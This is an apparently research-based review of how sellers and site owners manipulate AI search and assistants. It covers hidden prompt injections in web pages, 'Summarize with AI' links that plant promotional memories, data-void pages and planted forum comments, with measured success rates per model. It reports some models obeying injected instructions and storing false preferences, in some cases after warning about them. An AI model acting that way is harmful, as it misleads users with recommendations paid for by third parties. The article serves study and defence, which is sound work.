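For *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) fetched 110 web pages through a tool that Anthropic provides to developers and examined the returned text. It included page metadata, such as the short description that a site writes for search engines, for 101 pages and image descriptions for 96. Code comments and accessibility labels, two other places where people have hidden instructions, never appeared. The researchers hadn't written the pages, so they couldn't tell whether the tool had removed these or the pages had never contained any.

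OtterlyAI, a company that sells AI search monitoring, put white-on-white text on a nearly empty test site and asked assistants what the site said, including its address in most of the questions. OtterlyAI reported that Copilot and Claude returned the hidden text, while Gemini and ChatGPT found it only in their slower, more thorough modes. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode didn't find it. Perplexity responded that it could not fetch the page, so its result isn't evidence of how it handles hidden text.

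### Whether current models obey

The consultant Myriam Jessier tells marketers in Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* that "LLMs now ignore hidden prompt tricks". Jessier mainly cites documentation from Microsoft, Google and Meta, which shows that these companies have built defences but not how often the defences work. The article's only test used a web page with a hidden instruction to print one word five million times, and ChatGPT and Perplexity summarised the page normally. That instruction is about the easiest kind to catch, because it began with the best-known injection phrase and the task was absurd.

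*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) provides much better evidence for Jessier's view. The researchers tested 13 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 44 questions about health, finance, legal services and consumer technology. The models worked as search agents, and the researchers replaced the top search result with their own page promoting a particular product or service. In one version of the page, hidden code contained an instruction to the model. The models followed it in two of 572 attempts (0.3%), once each on two of Google's cheaper Flash models.

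In another version, the same hidden places contained a product claim written like evidence, with no instruction. This succeeded in 2.4% of attempts overall but in 18.2% on Gemini-3-Flash, where the hidden instruction had succeeded in only 2.3%. Gemini-3-Flash clearly received the hidden text, so failed extraction can't explain the instruction's low success rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to recognise orders but doesn't stop claims presented as evidence. Forged evidence in the search results themselves worked far better than anything hidden in the code, succeeding on average in 14% to 37% of attempts, depending on the type.

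Caville and colleagues found the same difference between orders and claims on two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. They asked for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in particular cities, saved the pages the search returned, and edited one to promote a real business it already mentioned. They then gave the model the same pages in the same order, so that only the edit could change the ranking. Another model had up to 20 attempts at each type of edit and saw the result of each attempt.

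Visible claims, such as an invented editorial ranking, took the business to first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for visible instructions. The researchers scored how far a business rose, from 0 for no change to 1 for a rise from outside the list to the top or close to it. Claims averaged 0.96 and instructions 0.21. On Sonnet 5, the newer and stronger model, visible instructions scored 0.04, and instructions in link and image attributes scored zero. The business never reached first place in 160 control runs with unedited pages, so chance doesn't explain the gains.

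Claims placed in the page's metadata, which visitors don't see, still reached first place in 9 of 16 trials. Jessier's conclusion is therefore right about bare orders but misleading about hidden text in general.

The two studies got different results for Haiku 4.5. It resisted all 44 hidden instructions and all 44 hidden claims in Chen and colleagues' test, but in Caville and colleagues' experiment even visible instructions had some effect on it, with a score of 0.38. The attackers in Caville and colleagues' experiment had 20 attempts with feedback, and they promoted a business that the page already covered. Chen and colleagues used one prepared text per question to promote a product or service the model had little reason to trust.

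Repeated attempts probably explain much of the difference. In the experiments that covered all 23 types of edit, none succeeded on Sonnet 5 at the first attempt, but 26% had succeeded by the twentieth. When the researchers retested the winning texts in new sessions, the business kept first place 58% of the time on Sonnet 5, compared with 94% on Haiku 4.5. Neither study used a live consumer product, and both guaranteed that the model would see the edited page.

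OtterlyAI did test live products. It added a hidden block to its test site that told AI systems to treat the site as a trusted source and to keep citing it in later conversations. No assistant complied, and OtterlyAI concluded that prompt injection does not work as a GEO tactic. But the results say less about obedience than the headline suggests:

| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude | Read the text and did not act on it |
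| Gemini | Read the instruction and told the user about it |
| Copilot | Refused to load the page, calling it unsafe |
| ChatGPT | Described a different website with a similar name |
| Google AI Mode | Made up a description from unrelated sites |
| Perplexity | Could not retrieve the page |
| Google AI Overviews | Did not search |

Only Claude and Gemini clearly had the chance to obey the hidden instruction in OtterlyAI's test. The instruction was explicitly labeled as a system override, which makes it easy for filters to catch. OtterlyAI tracked a question about what text the page contained, and nobody asked for a recommendation that the instruction could have changed. OtterlyAI also has a commercial interest, since its article recommends the company's own monitoring product as the remedy.

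Stories of chatbots recommending fake products don't settle the dispute either. In October 2026 the radio programme Marketplace described a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. Nothing in that account suggests that the researcher used a hidden instruction, and Thomas Germain's hot-dog article shows that a false claim can be enough to fool a chatbot.

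If a seller hides a plain instruction to recommend a product, current evidence suggests it will fail on most models from 2026. It may still work sometimes on cheaper models, or after the seller has revised it many times. Published tests cover only some of the models used in consumer products, and a company can change the model its search uses at any time.

### Filters, and answers that look wrong

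Copilot's refusal to load OtterlyAI's page shows that an injection can hurt the seller, because a filter that blocks the page also removes the seller's honest text. However, in Yin and colleagues' tests, a free detection model from Meta caught nearly all of the fixed instructions but almost none of the texts that another model had written for each product.

An injection that gets past the filter can still produce a strange answer. In the GitHub test, Claude 3 Opus cited the lab's real website in five of its seven answers, but in four of those it warned that the site couldn't be trusted. A reader who knew the lab would have noticed the problem at once, while someone comparing unfamiliar cameras lacks the knowledge to do so. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a manipulated ranking is hard to spot without knowing what the ranking would otherwise have been.

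Chen and colleagues had a model rate each answer's credibility from 0 to 1 without telling it whether an attack had taken place. Across all types of attack, including forged evidence, answers averaged 0.79 when the attack failed and 0.39 when it succeeded. A successful attack therefore often leaves signs that a careful reader could find.

The assistants were worse at finding those signs in their own answers. For the consumer technology questions, Chen and colleagues also asked each model to rate its own answers. After successful attacks, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while the independent model rated the same answers 0.30. The researchers did not test whether shoppers would notice anything wrong.

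## Injected instructions in commercial use: web pages and "Summarize with AI" links

Hidden instructions to recommend a product now fail on most models in laboratory tests, but website owners keep publishing them. Some marketers also put the instructions in links that open the reader's own AI assistant. Researchers have counted both kinds of attempt on live websites and in real emails. They have much less evidence of success, because a web scan can't show what an assistant told someone after reading a page.

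### Counting instructions on live pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Gemini, Google's language model, then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. People checked the remaining passages.

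Google needed the later stages because most of the first matches only quoted the phrases to explain them. Sewani (2026) describes the same difficulty in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report from the security company Forcepoint. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the page hides the text and whether the text is an instruction or only quotes one.

Some of the instructions that remained after Google's checks were pranks, such as invisible text telling assistants to change their tone. Others asked for extra context in AI summaries or were meant to keep AI systems away, in one case by directing them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files. Google also found SEO injections, which are meant to make assistants promote one business over others. Some were simple, but Google thought an automated SEO suite had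 generated one long, intricate injection and inserted it into the website's text. If so, some site owners may be publishing injections they have never read.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more detections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. That category covers theft and vandalism, not SEO, so the rise doesn't show that marketing injections are becoming more common. The scan leaves out most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google has left social media for a separate study.

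Google gave no estimate of how common injections are. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did. They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). After searching for 3,963 phrases and reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by purpose, and some had more than one:

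| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, for example by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

About a tenth of the injections were promotional. Of these, 1,040 promoted content or products, 542 demanded citations, 502 demanded positive reviews and 346 tried to insert links to a website. Some did more than one.

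Counting injections makes the practice look more widespread than it is. One website accounts for 541 of them because it repeats the same text on 540 pages. The text says that the page is the authoritative source on its subject and that the model should trust no other. The number of hosts, 139, is a better guide to how many site owners have tried promotion by injection.

On the other hand, the promotional category is too narrow. Another website has 1,262 instructions across 359 pages telling AI systems to send users to a particular domain. Khodayari and colleagues can't have put all of these in the reputation category, because with the 541 they would exceed its total of 1,521. Sewani found an instruction of this kind in nearly transparent one-pixel text and classed it as traffic hijacking.

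The scan also misses injections with unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but they had searched for phrases that do that. The search would probably miss a line that politely asks an assistant to mention a warranty, as well as instructions in images, most of those in other languages, and any that a website shows only to AI crawlers. Khodayari and colleagues treat their figures as a minimum.

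Site owners seem to leave the instructions in place after adding them. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Some owners may think the text works, but keeping it takes no effort, and they may have forgotten it.

### What the promotional pages tell the model to do

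Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases in March 2026. A spa in Costa Rica used hidden text to tell AI systems to write only a positive review, with invented comparisons to its competitors. A website impersonating a well-known betting company told AI systems that it was the company's official site in India and the only one to trust. That text was visible in the page's footer, where few visitors would look.

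The betting case would do more harm than the spa's if it worked, because it could send people to a scam. Unit 42 also rates severity by what the attacker intended rather than by actual harm. It classed 8.1% of the cases in its data as SEO poisoning, meaning attempts to get a malicious site recommended, while 28.6% only tried to make the model produce irrelevant output.

Advertisers can also aim an injection at the software that checks their adverts. Unit 42 found a scam advert for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, using tiny fonts, off-screen text, encoded text and several languages. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported injection built to get past an AI ad reviewer, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an injection worked on a deployed system.

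Sewani's ten cases include a personal website with a hidden paragraph in its footer. The paragraph tells AI systems to credit the owner by name, steer users toward his consulting services, and insert the word "cows" repeatedly. The repeated word doesn't promote his business, and Sewani suggests it is either a way to see whether the instruction worked or a deliberate attempt to corrupt the output.

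The reports disagree about how often injected text is hidden. Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of the injections they found as invisible to visitors, while Unit 42 found that the most common method, at 37.8%, was plain visible text. The main reason is probably that half of the injections in the first study were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Browsers don't display headers, but an AI search system that gives its model only the page's text would leave them out too, so much of this hidden text may never reach a model.

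Sewani thinks the same wording on several domains points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections, but they saw no proof of coordination. People copying a famous phrase from the same few articles would also produce this pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

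### Whether the instructions on these pages work

Sewani writes that in every case an AI agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". The report documents the text on the pages but no such action. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different real injections from their collection and had 13 models summarise the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%).

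Closed-source models such as OpenAI's followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models did so in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). Models followed it more often when they received only the page's plain text (3.9% of runs) than when they received its code (1.1%). The code shows that a passage is hidden, but AI search usually strips the code out, so the plain-text figure is more relevant to a seller. On plain text, the small models followed the instruction in 8% of runs and the other groups in 2.4% to 3.4%.

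These results agree with laboratory tests by Chen and colleagues, in which hidden instructions almost never worked on recent models. However, the 100 injections were of all kinds, and many asked for random numbers or nonsense that a model could easily recognise as foreign to a summary. A request to praise the page's own product would fit better in a summary. Recognising an injection also didn't always protect the model, which in six runs warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

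Job applicants and academics use the same trick on software that screens CVs and reviews papers. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections promoting job candidates, on 40 pages across 23 hosts, or 0.3% of their collection. In one of Unit 42's cases, a personal website contains instructions for AI systems to describe its owner as extremely qualified. The true number is likely to be much higher, because people send most CVs directly to employers, where web crawlers can't see them. Unit 42 also mentions papers that try to manipulate their reviews, but gives no count. Khodayari and colleagues found 502 demands for positive reviews, but classed them as aimed at search engines and customer-support software, so they don't show how many papers do this.

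### How a button can plant a preference

An injection on a web page has to get through retrieval, text extraction and the model's training against foreign instructions. A link can avoid all three, because the reader's own click delivers the text. Many websites now have buttons that offer to summarise the page with AI, and most of them do only that. The promotional version works as follows:

1. The website owner writes a prompt and places it inside the button's link, after the address of an assistant. Most large assistants accept links of this kind, which have plenty of innocent uses.
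2. The reader clicks to get a summary. The assistant opens, often with the reader already logged in, and takes the text from the link as the reader's message.
3. The message requests a summary of the page. It also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source for its subject.
4. The assistant writes the summary. If it follows the second request too, it saves a note about the company among the reader's own preferences.
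5. Weeks later the reader asks which product to buy. The assistant adds the saved note to the new conversation, and the answer may favour the company.

This is memory poisoning, in which an assistant stores an outsider's instruction or claim as if it were the user's own preference. A poisoned memory affects only one user but can influence many of their conversations, whereas an injection on a web page can affect anyone whose question retrieves that page. The seller doesn't need the page to rank well in later searches, and the user has no reason to connect the recommendation with a button they clicked weeks earlier.

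Accounts differ on whether the reader has to confirm the prompt before it runs. Reflectiz, a company that sells website monitoring, says in *AI Recommendation Poisoning* that the prompt runs immediately, with no confirmation. Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, argues in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* that the reader can see the prompt, edit it, or decline to run it. Assistants may handle these links differently, and a company can change how its assistant handles them at any time. A reader who has to press Enter has a chance to notice the extra request, though someone who only wanted a summary may not read the text closely.

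### Microsoft's study

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported on links to AI assistants they had found in 60 days of email traffic. The links contained 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a promotional memory in the assistant. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipes. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products.

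Most of the prompts asked for a summary and then told the assistant to treat the company as a trusted or authoritative source in future. The most aggressive ones tried to store complete marketing copy, including lists of product features. One promoted a domain name easily confused with a well-known website's. Microsoft also points out that a trusted website may have comments and forums that anyone can write in. An assistant told to trust the whole site might also trust its comments.

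The researchers did not measure how often the prompts worked. They demonstrated the full sequence with an invented website, which then appeared in the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. They said the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Microsoft's own Copilot. Their examples of a finance chief who signs a bad contract and a small business that loses its reserves are hypothetical.

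The figure of 50 counts different prompts, not emails, clicks or affected users. One prompt could have gone out in a single message or in a newsletter with a million readers. Microsoft's data came from email, so it excludes buttons that appear only on websites.

Reflectiz later found two such buttons on live websites. The first belonged to a company that sells cookie-consent software. Its blog offered summaries from four assistants, and the link also told the assistant to tag the article as a source of expertise. The second belonged to a web security vendor, on pages comparing it with its competitors. The button invited readers to ask an AI instead of taking the vendor's word, but its prompt told the assistant to base its summary only on the vendor's page and to save the vendor as a trusted source. The reader therefore got a biased answer even if the assistant saved nothing. Reflectiz says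 the effect of such prompts lasts indefinitely, but it didn't test whether any assistant had stored them.

### CiteMET and the tools that spread the method

Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that produce the buttons. The best known is CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", which the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt introduced in June 2025 with a free link generator and a WordPress plugin. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) compared the method to building an email list and called it "SEO for AI memory". Yesilyurt also suggested that shops promote the buttons before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when customers asked what to buy.

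Yesilyurt said the method was working and showed screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The screenshots don't show how many of the visits were due to the buttons rather than to general growth in the use of assistants, or whether an assistant saved anything. Yesilyurt expected few readers to click the buttons and acknowledged that the free version of ChatGPT might not be able to summarise a page from its address alone. As a workaround, Yesilyurt suggested putting the brand's name in the prompt itself.

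Other companies have since turned the idea into products. Markee lists several plugins that add the buttons to blogs, and Reflectiz found social-sharing plugins with built-in prompts designed to influence AI memory. In *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, LLMrefs promises that a click adds the brand to the assistant's conversation history and that site owners can track the resulting visits. A blogger who installs such a plugin may not know what the default prompt contains.

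Markee's article has the most detailed usage figures, from the food blog Leite's Culinaria. Its readers clicked the buttons 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to scale a recipe, 1,531 times to adapt one to a diet and only 745 times for a summary. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next, but the blog had also added written summaries to some pages, and the comparison has no control group. On a page with buttons but no written summary, clicks from search fell by 17%. Markee concludes that there is no evidence that the buttons improve rankings or citations.

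Markee still defends "Summarize with AI" links as similar to bookmarks, provided that the prompt is visible and the reader chooses to run it. But Markee's example prompt for a fish recipe combines a request for a summary with an instruction to associate the blog with expertise in seafood dinners. Search Engine Journal objects to this combination because the link doesn't warn readers that it is meant to change their assistant's memory. A button labelled "Remember this site" would meet the objection, and clicks on it would show how many readers want the service.

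### Whether assistants store the instruction

No published study seems to have measured how often current assistants store the instruction in a plain "remember us" link. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested whether text inside a document could make an assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drinks.

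They paired news articles, legal filings, code and other documents with 700 false memories. One version of the attack disguised the false memory as a user review at the end of the document. For the other, a language model wrote a reusable instruction, saw where it failed, and improved it over many rounds. In the set-up where the assistant itself decides what to save, as ChatGPT does, the assistants stored false preferences and beliefs at these rates:

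| Model | Fake review | Refined instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% |

Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals. The refined instruction took far more work to write than a marketer's one-line request would, so the first column may better reflect what a casual attempt in a document would achieve. The rates also depended on the software around the model. When a separate program read the conversation afterwards and chose what to save, the refined instruction succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

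Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results show that the problem exists in live products, but not how often an untested attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

A stored memory affects a later answer only if the assistant retrieves it and is influenced by it. The memory system retrieved the false memory 90% to 95% of the time when the user's next conversation was on a related subject, compared with 3% to 8% for unrelated subjects. Once retrieved, it shaped the assistant's behaviour in 42% of related conversations with GPT-5.4 and 85% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For GPT-5.5, the chance that a false memory is stored, retrieved and then influences the assistant is about 0.998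 × 0.92 × 0.54, or 50%. A seller's note about cameras would therefore do little until the user asked about cameras, which is when the seller wants it to work.

A link probably gives the seller better odds than a document, because its pre-filled prompt arrives as the user's own message. Pulipaka and colleagues found that assistants warned against saving memories from outside content still obeyed direct requests to save. A pre-filled prompt looks like a direct request unless the assistant keeps track of where the text came from.

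The seller also needs the reader to click the button, use an assistant with memory switched on, and later ask about the seller's field without having deleted the note. Pulipaka and colleagues had no need to test these steps. Microsoft tried and failed to reproduce earlier behaviour in Copilot, which suggests that at least one company has made the links less effective.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory attacks on AI agents, found that defences against ordinary prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), a benchmark that tracks planted instructions through long series of conversations, found that a single poisoned item could change an agent's behaviour in later sessions. Memory systems differed widely in how often they retrieved the item, whether it spread to other notes, and how much it affected what the agent did.

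## False or planted content that contains no instruction

Planted content is false or promotional material placed where AI search will read it, with no instruction to the model. A camera seller might post a fake review, or publish a list of the best cameras with its own at the top. In tests by Chen and colleagues and by Caville and colleagues, such claims changed recommendations far more often than hidden instructions did. False claims could mislead even a model that never obeyed instructions in page text, as Thomas Germain's hot-dog article showed.

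### Why models accept planted claims

Planted claims work best on questions that few other pages answer, a gap researchers call a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether an obscure supplement is safe for a child. If the seller invented the supplement's name, the seller also wrote every page about it. A list of search results might look odd enough to make the parent suspicious, but a fluent AI answer hides how thin the sources are.

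Guerra and colleagues set up 56 data voids on the live web, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. The figure was 42% for pages on established domains or on new domains that the researchers had submitted to search engines, so the remaining pages, which were left for search engines to find, must have done much worse. Only 27% of the planted content that the answers used or cited came with a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

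These figures assume that the user asks about the planted subject, perhaps because a forum post mentioned it. Guerra and colleagues did not count broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children. Their result therefore matters most for a seller with an invented ingredient or brand name. It matters less for a seller of ordinary cameras, who needs to appear when someone asks for the best camera under $500, a question thousands of pages already answer.

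Germain's article filled a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic, which made it easy to dominate. Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police by hula-hooping skill. When a Scientific American interviewer searched Google for it while interviewing Germain, the AI Overview described two of the made-up officers as real.

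The first claim to fill a data void can be hard to displace. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival hot-dog article ranking herself first, but the AI answer still named Germain. He told Scientific American that his claim probably had more support by then, from blog posts and from his own BBC article, which said the claim was untrue. If he is right, an article that debunks a false claim can strengthen it in AI answers.

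The commercial equivalent is a company's list of the best products in its field that ranks its own first. Germain mentioned a study in which ChatGPT cited such a page in about 44% of cases when asked for the best of something. He also found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial advice.

Models may also judge sources differently from people. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one real web passage supporting each answer and recorded which answer it chose, then edited the passages and repeated the test. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made the model slightly less likely to choose a passage's answer. The model chose a passage's answer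 much more often when they added an opening line saying that the text was about the question.

Wan and colleagues tested Llama 2, GPT-4 and other models of that time, instructing them to use only the supplied text and not background knowledge. The models tended to favor passages that closely matched the question, except for GPT-4, for which a close match did not predict which passage swayed the answer. When asked to rate how convincing a passage was, the models gave ratings that had little to do with which passages had swayed them.

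*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* is therefore more useful for understanding older models than current ones. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes a test for newer agents that keeps a false claim the same while changing the support for it. The claim appears first as a bare assertion, then inside an ordinary guide or review, and finally with ratings, certificates and user feedback attached. An agent has to work out whether that support is independent or whether one person wrote it all.

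In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Harold Triedman, a co-author of the Cornell Tech study of deep-research agents, says that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can still be especially convincing to a language model if it closely resembles the question.

### Planted comments in research reports

In that study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether planted text can affect answers to general questions, as a seller of ordinary products would need it to. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including Mexican restaurants near Austin, dating apps, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and cancelling a Comcast contract. Three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered them using Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

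Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites where ordinary users can post, mostly Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that the agent retrieved for two or more different questions, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. A seller can therefore add a comment to a page that many questions lead to, without predicting how a shopper will word theirs.

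For each agent and topic, Zhang and colleagues picked the user-written page that appeared most often. They invented something to promote, such as a restaurant or a dating app. Whenever the agent's search returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words praising the invention to the end of the page's search snippet before passing it to the agent. They did this because they considered it unethical to publish the text on real sites.

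| Agent | Altered snippet reached the agent | Reports naming the fake, when it did | Reports naming the fake, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The 38% to 51% range in the paper's abstract covers only the runs in which the altered snippet reached the agent, though the abstract can be read as referring to all reports. Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall share of affected reports to between 33% and 46%.

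The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. Among runs in which the agent saw the planted text, reports named an invented roadside assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency 0% to 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more cautious about unknown currencies. Product comparisons were also hard to influence, since someone comparing two particular vacuum cleaners has little use for a third. When the agent saw the planted text, the invented product appeared in 14% of reports for one agent and 18% for another. The attack could not begin for weight-loss supplements because almost no user-written page came up for more than one question.

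Very short texts were less effective. On the Comcast questions, eight words were usually enough to get the page cited, but reports named the fake in only 15% to 43% of exposed runs. With about 20 words, Co-STORM named it every time and STORM 89% of the time. Longer pages didn't protect the agents much. When Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of three complete Reddit threads per topic, 30% to 53% of exposed reports still named the fake.

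Some features of the test favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages from records of the agents' own searches, which a seller could only approximate by running similar searches. The model that wrote the planted passages had seen 80% of the questions in each topic. The snippet test also assumed that a search engine would choose the planted words for its snippet and that no moderator would delete the comment. However, the researchers made the attack harder by always putting their text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

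The headline on 404 Media's article therefore overstates the experiment, which did not touch the live Reddit site or attack any commercial product. For commercial agents, Zhang and colleagues could only count citations. Gemini Deep Research gave 12.1% of its 5,157 citations to user-generated sites, and one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service received 19 of them. OpenAI Deep Research gave such sites 3 of its 748 citations, so it seems much less exposed to manipulation through them, although an agent can use a page without citing it.

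According to 404 Media, moderators of the Reddit forum r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides because companies were flooding the forum with disguised promotion. One moderator described a thread in which a supposed patient asked for advice about cholesterol, waited for replies, and then edited in a link to an app. After such accounts, Zhang and colleagues ran 460 questions adapted from supplement forums through Co-STORM and planted mentions of a compound that doesn't exist. The compound reached the agent in 21.5% of runs and appeared in 10% of reports.

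Reddit told 404 Media that it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and will ask accounts it suspects are automated to prove that a human runs them. Tingwei Zhang doubts that moderators can solve the problem, because real people also post one-sentence restaurant recommendations.

### Three defences and their costs

Zhang and colleagues examined three ways to protect a deep-research agent.

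**Blocking user-written sites.** Zhang and colleagues removed eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results. This stops the attack through those sites, but Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An automated grader's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking degrades the reports more than this score shows, because it mostly measures how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but the loss they measured is very small. Blocking these sites also does nothing about others that accept posts from the public.

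**Screening the retrieved text.** An operator could have a language model check each snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only user-written pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33% to 61%. They did not measure how much planted text these checks would catch.

They did test statistical filters that need less computation and measure how predictable a text's wording is. These filters work against attacks that use strings of odd-looking tokens, which are highly unpredictable. But the planted recommendations were more predictable than genuine forum posts, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would discard real comments and keep the fakes. Even the best filter that flagged predictable text instead would pick the planted snippet out of a pair only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half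 by guessing.

Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with the report the agent wrote for the same question without planted text. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions in the same topic, so a similarity check on the finished report would not flag the manipulation. This comparison is weak because reports on the same question should resemble each other anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. But the result fits the attack, which adds a sentence or two to an otherwise normal report.

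### False posts on the live web

Zhang and colleagues refused to publish planted text. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did publish such text online for their study, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, after ruling out subjects such as health, finance and politics, and deleted their posts afterwards. The Fudan University team studied ten AI search tools. Four mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and a product the paper calls Google AI), and six mainly serve the Chinese-language web. Search Engine Journal points out that the paper doesn't specify which Google product was tested.

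The team first asked each tool 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. Six to ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. Not every cited page on those sites came from an ordinary user, but blocking the sites would remove much of what these tools cite, and would probably harm them far more than it harmed Co-STORM.

Next they wrote articles on three topics and posted them from ordinary accounts on nine sites that the tools already cited often. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", the widely discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. Each article contained made-up names and numbers so that the researchers could recognise their own material in an answer. They asked every tool five questions per topic each day for a week.

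| Topic | Tools that cited a post within a week | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a tool first cited a post and exclude tools that never cited one, so they overstate the overall effect. Across all tools, topics and days, 17.5% of answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

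All four English-language tools cited the invented concept. Only three tools cited the keyboard, all of them Chinese. Tools that cited a post didn't always repeat its claims. Perplexity linked to posts about the concept in 13 of 35 answers without repeating any planted detail, while Grok repeated a planted detail in 17 of 32 answers.

The simplest explanation is competition, since nobody else had written about the concept, while a question about which keyboard to buy has many real answers. But the topic, the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together, so Liu and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause.

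A follow-up makes the keyboard result less reassuring. Liu and colleagues invented ten more subjects, published three posts about each, and again questioned all ten tools for a week. Nine of the ten subjects appeared in the answers of at least one tool. An invented toy was cited in 23% of answers, an invented smart door latch in 22% and an invented snack shop in 51%. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread. This misreading suggests that the questions mentioned the subjects by name. If so, the result shows what customers would find if they asked about the toy by name, but not whether the tools would mention it to a parent asking for gift ideas.

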